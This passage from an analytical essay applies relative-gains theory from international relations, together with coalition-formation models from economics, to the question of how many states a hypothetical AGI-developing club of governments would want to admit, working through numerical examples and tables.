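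But a stronger state can use its power without going to war. If war would cost each side 4 in the 70% case, the stronger state could expect 19.1 from attacking, so it can credibly demand at least 1.1 more than the 18 it already has. The weaker state could expect only 5.9 from a war, so it would give up as much as 9.1 of its 15 to avoid one. It would end up with between 5.9 and 13.9, depending on which side bargained better. If it expects to keep less than 10, it should refuse the original deal, even though the deal would not lead to war.

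In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon considers two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and whose arms also affect how they settle other disputes. They can cooperate by arming less, but if they arm too little, one might be tempted to build up and attack the other. So even in a stable peace, each state may have some reason to care about the other's strength.

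### Gains that build on each other

In these examples, a gain matters because of what a state can do with it later. John Matthews, in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), argued that states should worry most about relative gains that accumulate, so that whoever gains more in one round has an advantage in the next.

Territory can work like this. In Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states repeatedly bargain over land, and the current division determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next period. A state that gives up a province therefore also weakens its bargaining position in all later talks.

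Suppose one state comes out of a deal 3 units ahead of another. After ten years, it will be 18.6 units ahead if its lead grows by 20% a year, but only 0.3 units ahead if its lead shrinks by 20% a year. A government that looked ten years ahead would worry roughly 60 times as much about the first case as the second. A government that thought only about the next year would see much less difference between them.

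Matthews's argument is in some tension with using a single k for each relationship. The same two governments could reasonably ignore a gap in gains in one deal but refuse another deal over a smaller gap. For example, they might agree to pool research on vaccines but not on AI that designs better AI, if a lead in AI compounds, which is still unsettled.

Some scholars thought that the worry about who gains more was usually too small to prevent cooperation, even between rivals. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that it would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He argued that the countries that threatened each other most were unlikely to gain very unequally from trade. He also pointed out that economic conflict can make a rival more dangerous, so a state that refuses a deal for the sake of its security may end up less secure.

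Liberman's second point applies to AGI at least as well as to trade, because a state that the club turns away has a new grievance. His first point applies less easily. Ordinary trade spreads gains across an economy, and a government has to tax and spend them before they become military power. AGI could strengthen an army much more directly, and a state that got it from the club might gain far more than the members did.

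### Fearon's two conditions

According to Fearon, relative gains prevent a mutually beneficial deal only if two conditions hold.

The first is that states can't commit to not using a relative gain to extract more later. An applicant to an AGI club could promise never to use its new power against the members, but the promise might be hard to enforce once the applicant had that power. The usual threat of retaliation may not help. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating is unattractive because the victim can punish it in every later meeting, but the cheat has nothing to fear if the first betrayal leaves the victim too weak to respond. Miller adds that if one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

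The second condition is that states can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their current relative power. This is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because the state that gains more can compensate the other. In the deal that gave one state 5 and the other 8, a payment of 1.5 would leave each with 6.5, and there would be no gap to object to, however large k is. A much smaller payment may be enough. A state with k = 2 valued the original deal at −1, but would accept it with any payment above 0.2. An equal division also solves the problem in the war example, because two economies of 16.5 are evenly matched and neither state has a reason to attack.

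Fearon complains that people who stress relative gains haven't explained when this second condition should hold. Grieco had answered a similar criticism by saying that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible that they would routinely bargain the problem away. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what stops states from bargaining it away.

Fearon suggests two explanations. One is that states may be very averse to risk and unsure how the gains will turn out. This could easily apply to AGI, since nobody knows in advance how much power a particular state would get from it. A payment that looked fair when a state joined could turn out to be far too small.

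The other explanation is that states can't agree on how to divide the gains. They may not agree on what it would mean to preserve their relative power. Suppose one state has power 20, another has power 10, and cooperation would create 6 more. If they split the 6 equally, the larger state stays 10 units ahead, but its share of their combined power falls from 67% to 64%. If they split it two to one, the shares stay the same, but the larger state's lead grows to 12. Each state can therefore claim that the division it prefers is neutral.

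Miller, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, goes further and says that all gains are relative. When two states divide something, such as disputed land, more for one means less for the other. China and India agreed in 1993 to accept the existing line along their contested border. Miller counts this as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted, even if better relations followed. He calls such later benefits dividends.

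This describes shares of power well, because they always add up to 100%. It fits less well where cooperation creates something new, such as a medicine. It seems odd to treat a shared cure as a side effect of the real bargain.

### When hard bargaining looks like fear of relative gains

Fearon thinks scholars have often confused relative-gains problems with bargaining problems. A bargaining problem arises when both sides would prefer any of several possible deals to no deal, but disagree about which is best. Suppose two states can choose between a deal that gives the first state 5 a year and the second 8, and one that gives the first 8 and the second 5. If the first state turns down the deal that gives it 5, it may simply be hoping to get 8 for itself, even if it appears to resent the other state's 8.

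One way to tell these motives apart is to offer the first state 5 a year and cut the other's gain to 5. A state that objected only to the gap would accept, but one holding out for 8 would not. Another test is to convince the first state that 5 is the most it will ever get. The state holding out for 8 should then accept, while a state with a k above 5/3 would still refuse. Outsiders rarely get to run such tests, so a refusal on its own is weak evidence that a government cares about rank.

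How long a deal is likely to last also matters. Keohane and other neoliberals thought that states would cooperate more readily if they expected to interact for a long time, because the threat of retaliation would be stronger. Fearon agrees that a longer horizon makes a deal easier to enforce, but adds that it gives states more reason to bargain hard over the terms.

In the example, suppose that any deal would end on a fixed date ten years from now. The first state would get 50 in total by accepting 5 a year today. It would get more by holding out for 8 a year if the other side gave way within three years and nine months. If the end date were only one year away, the first state would get more by holding out only if the other side gave way within four and a half months. Fearon uses this reasoning to help explain long stalemates, such as the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands,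 and the arms competition of the early Cold War.

The terms of an AGI club could last a very long time, especially if they settled who controlled the most powerful systems. Founders might therefore spend years arguing over shares and voting rights, even if none of them cared about rank for its own sake. An applicant could find it hard to tell the delay from a decision to keep the club small.

Fearon also notes a pressure against holding out. When several states negotiate, one that waits too long may find that the rest have signed without it. During the talks on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that launched the European single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area without Britain whenever negotiations with it got stuck. The threat works best against states that the others can do without. A country with little to offer an AGI club would have to accept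 the terms offered, while one that made the most advanced chips could hold out longer.

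## Do relative-gains concerns fade when more states are involved?

Grieco's formula compares a state with a single partner, so whatever the partner gains counts against the deal. But the world has nearly 200 states, and two that cooperate may both pull ahead of all the rest. Snidal (1991) bases the strongest objection to the realist argument on this point in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He agrees that a concern with relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states, but argues that it matters much less among more than two, and too little to support the realists' general pessimism about cooperation.

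### From two states to many

The average gap, which compares a state's gain with the average gain of all other states, shows how this works. Suppose two states make a deal that leaves every other state as it was. Each one's payoff is then

payoff = own gain − r × partner's gain ÷ (number of states − 1)

A government counts its partner's whole gain against its own in a world of two states, but only a tenth of that gain in a world of 11, because the partner is then one of ten states the government compares itself with.

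Take the deal that gave one state 5 and its partner 8. The state that gets 5 would see it as follows:

| States in the world | Payoff at r = 0.5 | Payoff at r = 1 | At r = 1, it refuses if its partner gains more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 11 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 50 |

A state that cares only about rank refuses this deal when there are two states but accepts it when there are three. It still falls 3 behind its partner, but it moves 5 ahead of the third state, so it is 1 ahead on average.

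Refusing also becomes less attractive, because the partner can make the same deal with another state. If the third state took the 5 and the partner got its 8, the state that refused would fall behind the other two by 6.5 on average.

When two partners gain equally from a deal, neither falls behind the other, and both gain relative to every state outside it. If they were the only two states and cared only about rank, they would have no reason to make the deal, because it would not change their relative position. With a third state outside the deal, they do have a reason. Concern with rank can therefore encourage states to form a group.

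### More states and the temptation to cheat

The number of states also affects whether partners keep their promises. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, players who care only about their own losses can sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting is at least 20%. At r = 0.5, cheating is more attractive because it also sets the other player back, so in a world of two states the chance must be at least 73%. With one bystander that neither gains nor loses, the threshold falls to 52%, and with nine it falls to 28%.

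Snidal thinks the two-state case gives scholars a good reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But he adds that relative gains matter much less if the absolute gains don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, concern about rank has to create the temptation to cheat rather than just add to an existing one.

Suppose two states get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If states put no weight on relative gains (r = 0), neither has a reason to cheat on a partner that cooperates. If these are the only two states in the world, cheating becomes worthwhile once r passes 0.25. With three states, r must pass 0.5, and with five or more, no value of r is high enough.

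### When a few states dominate

Snidal allows one exception. If a few states matter much more than the rest, he accepts that relative gains may still influence how states cooperate.

The average gap hides this exception, because it gives every other state the same weight. Few governments see the world like that. India is unlikely to average Pakistan's gains with Peru's. If a government instead gives each state its own weight, and the weights add up to 1, its payoff from a deal becomes

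payoff = own gain − r × partner's weight × partner's gain

At r = 1, a state now refuses the deal of 5 and 8 if its partner has more than 62.5% of the weight, whether the rest belongs to one state or to 200. Many pairs of rivals can therefore treat each other almost as if they were alone, even in a world with many states.

Advanced AI could well fall under the exception if the United States and China see each other as their main rivals. Suppose the American government gives China 80% of the weight and each of four allies 5%, and can make a deal worth 1 to itself and 2 to its partner. At r = 1, the deal is worth 0.9 with an ally and −0.6 with China. With these invented numbers, a concern with rank would rule out a joint project with China but hardly affect one with an ally. The American government might then exclude China and still admit a dozen smaller states.

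Advanced AI could also create the exception. If ten states each have power 1 and each government weighs the others by their power, it gives every other state 11% of the weight. If two states then build AGI together and it multiplies their power by ten, each faces a partner with power 10 and eight outsiders with power 1, so the partner gets 56% of the weight. If AGI only doubled their power, the partner would get 20%.

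A state might choose a partner because the partner was just one of many states, and later find that it had become its main rival. A government that foresaw this would compare itself mainly with its partner from the start. This argument depends on AGI putting coalition members far ahead of outsiders. If outsiders stayed close behind, the partner would stand out much less.

### The exchange of 1993

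Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell, and they answered him, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed Snidal to avoid realist arguments he should have confronted. He called Powell's model constructive, but said it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains.

Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof meant to show that the impact of relative gains diminishes as the number of states rises, even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco. In his reply, Powell discussed the value of making different assumptions about what states want and the constraints they face. Snidal and Powell both said they were building on realism as well as neoliberalism.

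If Snidal's proof is sound, critics can no longer blame the result on those particular assumptions. But no proof can show how much attention a real government pays to each additional state. Grieco's account of k suggests this attention is very uneven, since he expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally. If a government watches one adversary closely and ignores most other states, adding another hundred states will barely affect its decisions.

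Powell's approach suggests asking instead whether the additional states change what a rival could do with its gains. In the earlier war example, the state with an economy of 18 was tempted to attack because it had a 70% chance of winning. If a third state would help the victim and so cut the attacker's chance to 40%, the attacker could expect only 13.2, even before subtracting the cost of the war, and would do better to keep its 18. The smaller state could then safely accept the deal.

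A third state likely to join the attacker would have the opposite effect. In a model like this, the number of states matters less than which side they would take.

### Percentages and states that break up

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, later criticized the result on different grounds, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions that scholars had left unstated. The first is that states compare their gains in absolute amounts, when he thinks they compare percentages. The second is that additional states bring new power into the world. In his view, the number of states now rises because existing states break up, which adds no new power. He finds that with both assumptions corrected, relative-gains concerns can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases.

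Adding a state does not by itself let another state get ahead through a deal. Suppose two states, each with power 20, make a deal that gives each of them 2. Both grow by 10%, so neither gains on the other. Now suppose the second state splits into two halves with power 10 each, and the first makes the same deal with one of them. The first state again grows by 10%. Its partner grows by 20% and the other half doesn't grow, so together the halves grow by 10%, and the first state has not gained on them overall.

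| How the third state appears | First state's average gap in absolute gains | First state's average gap in percentage gains |
|---|---|---|
| There is no third state | 0 | 0 |
| An extra state with power 20 appears | 1 | 5 points |
| The second state breaks in half | 1 | 0 |

The first state's position fails to improve only if it compares percentage gains and the third state comes from a break-up. The result would be the same if the second state broke into ten pieces. Each piece would have power 2, so the partner would double its power while the other nine gained nothing, and the average gain across the ten would still be 10%.

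In this example, a break-up does not change the first state's relative position, a stronger result than Mosher claims in general. He uses his argument to predict how the chances of cooperation change when a state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did, or when states merge, as in his example of the European Union.

The break-up of states matters little to an AGI club, because the number of states is unlikely to change much while governments decide whom to admit. How they measure relative gains matters more. Suppose a founder has power 100 and an applicant has power 5, and that AGI would add 50 to the founder and 10 to the applicant. The founder's lead would grow from 95 to 135. But the applicant would gain more in percentage terms, 200% against 50%, and the founder would go from being 20 times as powerful as the applicant to being ten times as powerful.

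A founder that thinks in percentages would therefore be warier of small applicants than one that thinks in absolute amounts. It might be too wary, since its share of the two states' combined power falls only from 95% to 91%, and an applicant with a tenth of its power would still be too weak to dominate it.

### Groups of more than two

Snidal's result also has a limit that matters more for clubs. In *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project description in the European Union's CORDIS database, the researcher points out that Snidal drew very general conclusions from a model of only two cooperating states facing one or more outsiders. The researcher also claims to have shown, in a master's dissertation, that these conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states if the states care about both absolute and relative gains.

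A project description is weak evidence for a mathematical claim, but the result reverses in a simple example. Suppose a state can pay 1.5 to clean up some pollution, and each clean-up is worth 1 to every state. No state would do this alone. If two states agree to each pay for a clean-up, every state receives 2, so the two that paid gain 0.5 each and every other state gains 2.

With no outsiders, the two states stay level and accept the agreement at any r below 1. With one outsider, they refuse once r passes 0.4, and with nine, once r passes 0.27. Each additional outsider is another state that gets ahead at their expense, so concern with rank becomes a larger obstacle as the number of states grows.

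In Snidal's setting, two partners can pull ahead of outsiders because the outsiders gain nothing. The same would be true of an AGI club that kept its benefits to itself. But if outsiders could steal the club's models, or buy its medicines for less than they were worth, they would gain something without paying for the research, and the members would pull ahead by less. Such a club would fall somewhere between Snidal's case and the clean-up agreement.

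The Colchester project listed several other situations that neither Snidal's model nor the researcher's own could properly represent. In one, all states cooperate to produce an excludable good. In another, members of a large group can leave to join a different group of cooperators. The project planned to work out what would happen in each if states cared about absolute gains, relative gains, or both. According to CORDIS, it would then compare the answers with the record of organisations such as NATO, the European Union and GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. An AGI club resembles these situations more than it resembles a deal between two states.

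### More states, more members and more rivals

"More states" can mean more states in the world, more states in the club, or more rivals of comparable size. The table shows how each affects a member's position in a simple case where AGI gives every club member 1 and every outsider 0. In the first two rows, a member gives all other states equal weight. In the last row, it compares itself only with rivals of its own size.

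| What increases | Example | Member's average gap |
|---|---|---|
| States in the world | The club has two members, and the world grows from 3 states to 11 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| States in the club | The world has 11 states, and the club grows from 2 members to 6 | Falls from 0.9 to 0.5 |
| Rivals of comparable size | One such rival is in the club, and the total number of such rivals grows from 1 to 4 | Rises from 0 to 0.75 |

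Snidal's result is about the number of states in the world. As that number grows, two cooperating states gain relative to more outsiders, so each cares less about what its partner gains.

Admitting a new member is different because the number of states in the world stays the same, and one of them moves from outside the club to inside. Existing members lose their lead over that state. In a world of 11 states, each admission lowers a member's average lead over the others by 0.1, until it reaches zero when all 11 have joined. Two states that cared only about rank would therefore have good reason to form a club, and good reason to close it afterwards unless newcomers brought something with them.

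In a world with more states, each newcomer is less of a threat, but admitting everyone is no safer. With 101 states, each admission would reduce a member's gap by only 0.01, so even a small contribution from the newcomer could make up for it. But the two founders could admit 99 more states, and admitting them all would again reduce the gap to zero. How many members an incumbent would want depends on how much each one contributes as well as how much it reduces the gap.

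The number of comparable rivals affects which applicants an incumbent fears. If it compares itself with only one serious rival, it loses its whole lead by admitting that rival, but it can admit smaller states without losing rank. If it has four serious rivals, it loses only a quarter of its lead by admitting one of them.

Liberman argues that gaps in gains are also less dangerous when there are several great powers because alliances are more fluid. A state is unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less, since the partner whose growth it holds back might have been its ally in the next crisis. When there are only two great powers, neither can expect the other's gains to strengthen its own side.

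This reasoning is more reassuring for trade than for AGI, because admission to an AGI club could turn a minor state into a serious rival. Suppose a founder has power 10 and an applicant has power 2, and AGI adds 20 to each. The founder's lead is still 8, but it goes from being five times as powerful as the applicant to less than one and a half times as powerful (30 against 22). If the founder then admitted three more states like this one, it would have created four rivals of comparable power.

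## How many members would an incumbent want?

An incumbent, a state already in the club, has to weigh the rank it loses with each admission against what the newcomer brings. Its preferred club size depends on how these two effects change as the club grows. Suppose the world has ten equal states and k of them belong to the club. The numbers are invented, so they show how the argument works but not how large the effects would be.

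### Newcomers that bring nothing

Suppose each member gains g from AGI, outsiders gain nothing, and newcomers contribute nothing. If there are N states in the world, a member's average gap is

g(N − k)/(N − 1)

With ten states, each admission therefore reduces the gap by a ninth of g. A member's absolute gain stays at g throughout, so its payoff is

g[1 − r(k − 1)/(N − 1)]

A member does best alone whenever r is above 0. The coalition is therefore a self-limiting club, in which incumbents refuse willing applicants because they would lose more than they gain by admitting them.

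This preference can be very weak, though. At r = 0.05, a sole owner that admitted all nine other states would lose only 5% of its payoff, and a small fee from each of them could easily change its mind. So it matters how much a newcomer has to bring. If the kth member raises every incumbent's gain by some percentage, the incumbents are better off admitting it when that percentage exceeds

r/(N − 1 − r(k − 1))

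| Member to be admitted | Increase needed at r = 0.25 | Increase needed at r = 0.5 | Increase needed at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.9% | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Fifth | 3.1% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Eighth | 3.4% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Tenth | 3.7% | 11.1% | No increase is enough |

In the earlier world of three states, a first partner had to raise the founder's gain by a third at r = 0.5. With ten states, the partner has to raise that gain by only 5.9%, because it is one of nine states the founder compares itself with. But the required increase grows as the club adds members, because when most states are already in, any improvement a newcomer brings goes mainly to states the incumbent wants to stay ahead of.

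### Members that pool equal resources

Equal states might bring equal resources. Suppose each member's gain is then a × k, so that a club of four gives each member twice as much as a club of two. The second member doubles the founder's gain, the fifth raises it by 25%, and the tenth by 11%. Each newcomer therefore adds a smaller percentage than the one before, while the percentage needed to justify admitting it goes up. A member's payoff is

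a × k × [1 − r(k − 1)/(N − 1)]

which is highest near k = (N − 1)/(2r) + 1/2. With a = 1 and ten states, the payoffs are:

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Even a state that cares only about rank wants four partners, because five states that pool their resources gain a large lead over the other five. At r = 0.75, the best coalition size is six or seven. At r = 0.5, an incumbent is indifferent between nine members and ten, and at lower values of r it admits everyone.

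The threshold of one half holds for any number of states, because the last newcomer always changes an incumbent's payoff by a(1 − 2r), which is negative only if r is above one half. So if newcomers bring as much as the founders did, incumbents exclude someone only if they care more about rank than about absolute gains. In the earlier invented breakdown of AGI's value, r was 0.375 when military power made up a quarter of the value and 0.625 when it made up half. An incumbent would admit everyone in the first case and stop at eight of the ten states in the second.

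Newcomers may add less than the founders did, because a club that already has plenty of chips and most of the scarce researchers probably gains little from another member. If a club must quadruple in size to double each member's gain, a state that cares only about rank wants three members instead of five, and exclusion becomes worthwhile once r passes about 0.33. Newcomers could instead add more than the founders did, for example if a project fails without a critical mass of computing power. If doubling the club quadruples each member's gain, the same state wants seven members, and exclusion becomes worthwhile only once r passes about 0.68.

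### Firms that keep competitors out

Economists have found a similar pattern among firms that care only about their own profits. In *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, Yi (1998) studies firms that share assets, such as research or a network of cash machines, while still competing for customers. Each of N identical firms starts with one unit of assets. Each member of a joint venture of k firms can use all k units, which lowers its costs.

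When the venture admits another firm, each incumbent can use one more unit, but the newcomer can use the whole pool. The newcomer becomes a much stronger competitor, and the incumbents may lose more from that than they save on costs. The ten states with pooled resources face the same imbalance. When a club grows from five members to six, each incumbent's gain rises by 1, while the newcomer's rises from 0 to 6.

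Under Yi's first rule, any firm may join, and all N firms end up in one venture because a firm in a smaller group always gains by moving to a larger one. His second rule lets members restrict entry. It uses a procedure from Bloch (1996), *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, in which one firm proposes a group and each proposed member accepts or refuses in turn. A firm that refuses makes a counterproposal. If everyone accepts, the group forms and can then neither admit anyone else nor break up.

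Under this rule, in a simple version of the model where each extra unit of assets cuts costs by the same amount, the large venture has about (3N + 1)/4 members, where N is the number of firms. With ten firms, eight join the large venture and the other two form their own. Yi takes this result from Bloch's *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (1995), which found that such associations of firms end up unequal in size and inefficient.

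In the ten-state example, an incumbent would choose a club of eight at r = 0.6. Yi's firms don't value rank, but they act as if they did because a competitor's lower costs reduce their own sales. Powell's states similarly worry about relative gains only because a rival could use them in a war. If the excluded firms couldn't combine, Yi's profit formula implies that the large venture would stop at six members, not eight like the club of states. The prospect of a rival group therefore makes incumbents more willing to admit others.

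In Yi's formula, a firm's profit is proportional to the square of

A + (N + 1)k − S

where A measures the size of the market, k is the size of the firm's own venture, and S is the sum of the squared sizes of all the ventures. With ten firms and A = 100, set the profit of each firm at 100 when all ten share one venture. If eight firms exclude the other two, the eight earn 119 each and the two earn 24 each.

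The excluded firms might offer to pay for admission. Joining would raise their profits by about 151.8 in total but cost the eight incumbents about 152.1, so even handing over the entire gain would not quite compensate the incumbents. Consumers would benefit from the lower prices a wider venture brings, but they have no say in who joins. In larger markets, with A above about 210, the full venture brings the highest total profit, and payments could in principle bring everyone in.

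The ten states differ from the firms here. The states' average gaps always add up to zero, so at any r below 1 their combined payoff is highest when every state belongs. Outsiders could then compensate the incumbents for their lost rank and still gain from joining, if the two sides could agree on a payment and trust each other to keep the deal.

Yi also finds that the size of the venture depends on how much an already large pool gains from more assets. If each extra unit cuts costs by less than the one before, ten firms may split into groups of six, three and one. If the savings grow fast enough, all ten share one venture, even though the incumbents could have kept some of them out. This agrees with the ten-state example, where the club is larger when later newcomers add more.

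Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a group restricts entry. In an American antitrust case that Yi describes, Dean Witter, the issuer of the Discover card, complained that Visa had harmed it by refusing to admit it. Visa replied that its rules protected its past investment in the network, and that admitting Dean Witter would reduce competition between the two cards. An AGI club could also say that it was protecting its past investment, and it might be sincere. If states could join at no charge once others had built AGI, each would have a reason to wait, and fewer would pay for the work.

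Exclusion can cause large losses. In Yi's example with four firms, the loss is 21.5% of the greatest possible benefit to firms and consumers together. Governments can sometimes intervene. In 1993, three rival ventures in high-definition television merged into a "Grand Alliance" after the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, strongly urged them to. An AGI club of states would have no regulator with authority over it.

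### When rank means a share of power

The results change if states care about their share of all power. Suppose each of ten states starts with power 1 and AGI raises a member's power to 10, however many members there are. Each member's share is then

10/(10 + 9k)

Suppose also that every newcomer brings each incumbent a fixed benefit, such as a yearly payment, that the incumbent values as highly as 4 or 5 percentage points of power. The last two columns add this benefit to the share:

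| Members | Member's share of power | Points lost through the latest admission | Payoff at 4 points per newcomer | Payoff at 5 points per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 36% | 17 | 40 | 41 |
| 3 | 27% | 9 | 35 | 37 |
| 4 | 22% | 5 | 34 | 37 |
| 5 | 18% | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| 7 | 14% | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 46 | 55 |

The founder loses 17 points when the second member joins, because its monopoly ends. It loses only 1 when the tenth joins, because it already shares its advantage with eight others. If each newcomer brings the same fixed benefit, the founder does best either alone or in a club of all ten. It prefers to be alone when that benefit is 4 points and prefers the full club when it is 5.

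A founder that would like a club of ten might still never build one. At 5 points per newcomer, a full club gives it 55, compared with 53 if it stays alone. But if it admits states one at a time, its payoff first falls to 37 and doesn't recover until the tenth state joins. If it doubts that the later states will join, it has good reason not to start.

The club's final size therefore depends heavily on the number of founders. Once a club has four members, it gains more than it loses from each further admission, even if it loses 4 points per newcomer. With the same ten states and the same technology, four states that built AGI together would go on to admit the other six, while a state that built it alone would admit no one.

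These figures assume that the tenth newcomer brings as much as the first, which is generous. They also assume that newcomers don't make AGI itself more powerful. Suppose instead that AGI adds an amount a to a sole member's power and k times as much to each member of a club of k. A state that cares only about its share of power would then choose as follows:

| Power that AGI adds for a sole owner (a) | Sole owner's share | Best size | Share at that size |
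|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 4 | 12.1% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 2 | 21.4% |
| 9 | 52.6% | 1 | 52.6% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 1 | 91.8% |

When AGI adds very little to a state's existing power, the best size is five, the same as with the average gap. The best size falls as AGI becomes more powerful, and once *a* exceeds 3.5 the founder wants no partners. A share can't exceed 100%, so a founder that holds nearly all the power has little to gain from a partner. If *a* is 100, a second member would cut the founder's share from 92% to 49%, even though it would almost double the founder's absolute power.

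Unlike the share, the average gap has no ceiling, so an incumbent who measures power this way could still want a club of five however powerful AGI is. The share is probably the better measure if AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because then what matters is whether anyone else can resist. The average gap makes more sense for wealth, because a state's lead in wealth can keep growing without limit.

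### Who the newcomer is

So far every outsider has counted equally. If a government instead gives each state its own weight, as in the example of the United States and China, its concern about a particular state is r times that state's weight. It should then admit an applicant only if

the applicant's contribution > concern about the applicant × the applicant's gain

Suppose r is 0.5, and each newcomer would gain 10 and add 0.5 to the gain of every state already inside. A founder that gave the other nine states equal weight would put a weight of about 0.056 (0.5/9) on each one's gain. Admitting one would lower the founder's payoff by 0.56 (0.056 × 10) and raise it by only 0.5, so the founder would admit nobody.

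Now suppose that the founder gives 60% of the weight to one chief rival and 5% to each of the other eight states. Admitting the rival would cost it 3, but admitting any of the others would cost only 0.25. It would therefore admit all eight and exclude the rival. (Each newcomer also benefits the other members, which counts slightly against it but doesn't change these results.)

In both cases r is 0.5, but one club has one member and the other has nine. When rivalries are concentrated like this, concern about rank affects which states get in much more than how many do. Members of a large club may still care about rank, because they may have excluded the only state whose rank worries them.

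The rule can also favour a rival over a harmless state. A rival that made the world's best chips might contribute 4 and be worth admitting, while a distant country that contributed only 0.2 would not be.

With several incumbents, each one's rivalry can exclude another state. Suppose the ten states form five pairs of rivals, and each gives its own rival 60% of the weight and every other state 5%. If all members must agree to an admission, the club can admit only one state from each pair, so it stops at five members. Four of them would welcome any given remaining state, but the fifth, its rival, would veto it.

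### Open and exclusive membership

Incumbents can act on these preferences only if the rules let them. Under open membership any state may join, while under exclusive membership the incumbents must agree to admit it.

In the example with pooled resources, suppose that states care only about rank and five of them have formed a club. Each outsider has a payoff of −2.8 because it has fallen behind the members. Joining would raise its payoff to 2.7, so under open membership it would join, and so would the rest. All ten would then have a payoff of zero, the same as if AGI had never existed, even though each would have gained 10 in absolute terms. A state that left would fall to −9, so none would leave. Open membership therefore leads to the largest club even when none of the founders wants one.

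The founders are unlikely to choose that rule if they can foresee this. Sonin, Egorov and Acemoglu (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs*, observe that current members of international unions and private clubs decide whom to include and exclude under the current rules. A newcomer soon has the same reasons to refuse others. In the club with pooled resources, a state that cares only about rank would be eager to become the sixth member and would then vote against a seventh.

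By contrast, almost all major environmental treaties let any country join, according to Finus. Each new signatory helps the others, but he gives three reasons why members might still want a say in who joins. A newcomer might agree to join only if existing members promise to do more, which could drive some of them out. It might join for the sake of its reputation and then break the rules. And each extra member makes it harder to agree on anything ambitious if later decisions have to be unanimous.

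Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, compare six sets of rules, from open membership to several kinds of exclusive membership that require different degrees of unanimity. In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (2009), they find that when outsiders benefit from a coalition, exclusive membership and requiring more consent both make agreements easier to sustain. Among Yi's firms, by contrast, a right to refuse newcomers prevents the widest venture from forming.

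The difference is whether a coalition helps or harms outsiders. Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, credits Yi with showing that this distinction is useful. A pollution agreement helps outsiders, so its members are tempted to leave. A trade area harms outsiders, so a member that leaves while the others stay together is at a disadvantage.

Unanimous consent alone doesn't explain why a coalition is small. Ray and Vohra's pollution coalitions also need every member's agreement, but in their four-country example the three that cooperate would welcome the fourth, because they earn 5.5 each without it and would earn 8 each with it. In a self-limiting club, by contrast, outsiders want to join and the members refuse.

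How much of an AGI club's technology leaks out could affect both whether outsiders want to join and whether incumbents want to admit them. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* examines groups whose research also benefits firms outside them. Firms are tempted to stay out and use the results for free, and a coalition of the whole industry rarely forms under either open or exclusive membership. If outsiders could easily copy the club's models, some might not bother to apply. Better security would give them more reason to apply, but it would also give incumbents a bigger lead to protect.

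### Votes that change later votes

Each admission also changes who votes on the next one. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies decisions of this kind, where today's choice affects who will hold power tomorrow. Its two general conclusions both bear on the size of an AGI club.

An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable. Suppose a club has members with power 3, 4 and 5, each of which wants as large a share as possible, and any group with more than half the club's power can expel the rest. Any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. The weaker one can foresee this, so it refuses to take part, and all three remain. A club may therefore stay larger than its strongest members would like.

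The other conclusion is that members may resist a change that would benefit them because of what it would lead to. Take the five pairs of rivals again, but let a majority of members decide on admissions. Two founders that aren't rivals would both gain at once from admitting a third state. With three members, though, any two can outvote the other, and each founder's rival has only one certain opponent. A founder that expected its rival to get in eventually would compare these outcomes:

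| Outcome | Founder's payoff |
|---|---|
| Five members, none of them its rival | 10.9 |
| Two members | 10.3 |
| Ten members, with its rival admitted last | 9.1 |

Under majority rule, the incumbent would rather stop at two members, even though it would like a club of five. With a veto, it could safely admit three more states. Giving each member a veto can therefore make a club larger as well as smaller. The veto works best when members fear different states and don't mind most of the others.

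### Unanimity and the most rank-sensitive member

A veto has the opposite effect when one member cares much more about rank than the others. For example, in the club with pooled resources, where states weigh all others equally, the five founders might have r values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The first three would like all ten states to join. The founder with r = 0.6 would stop at eight, and the founder with r = 1 would stop at five.

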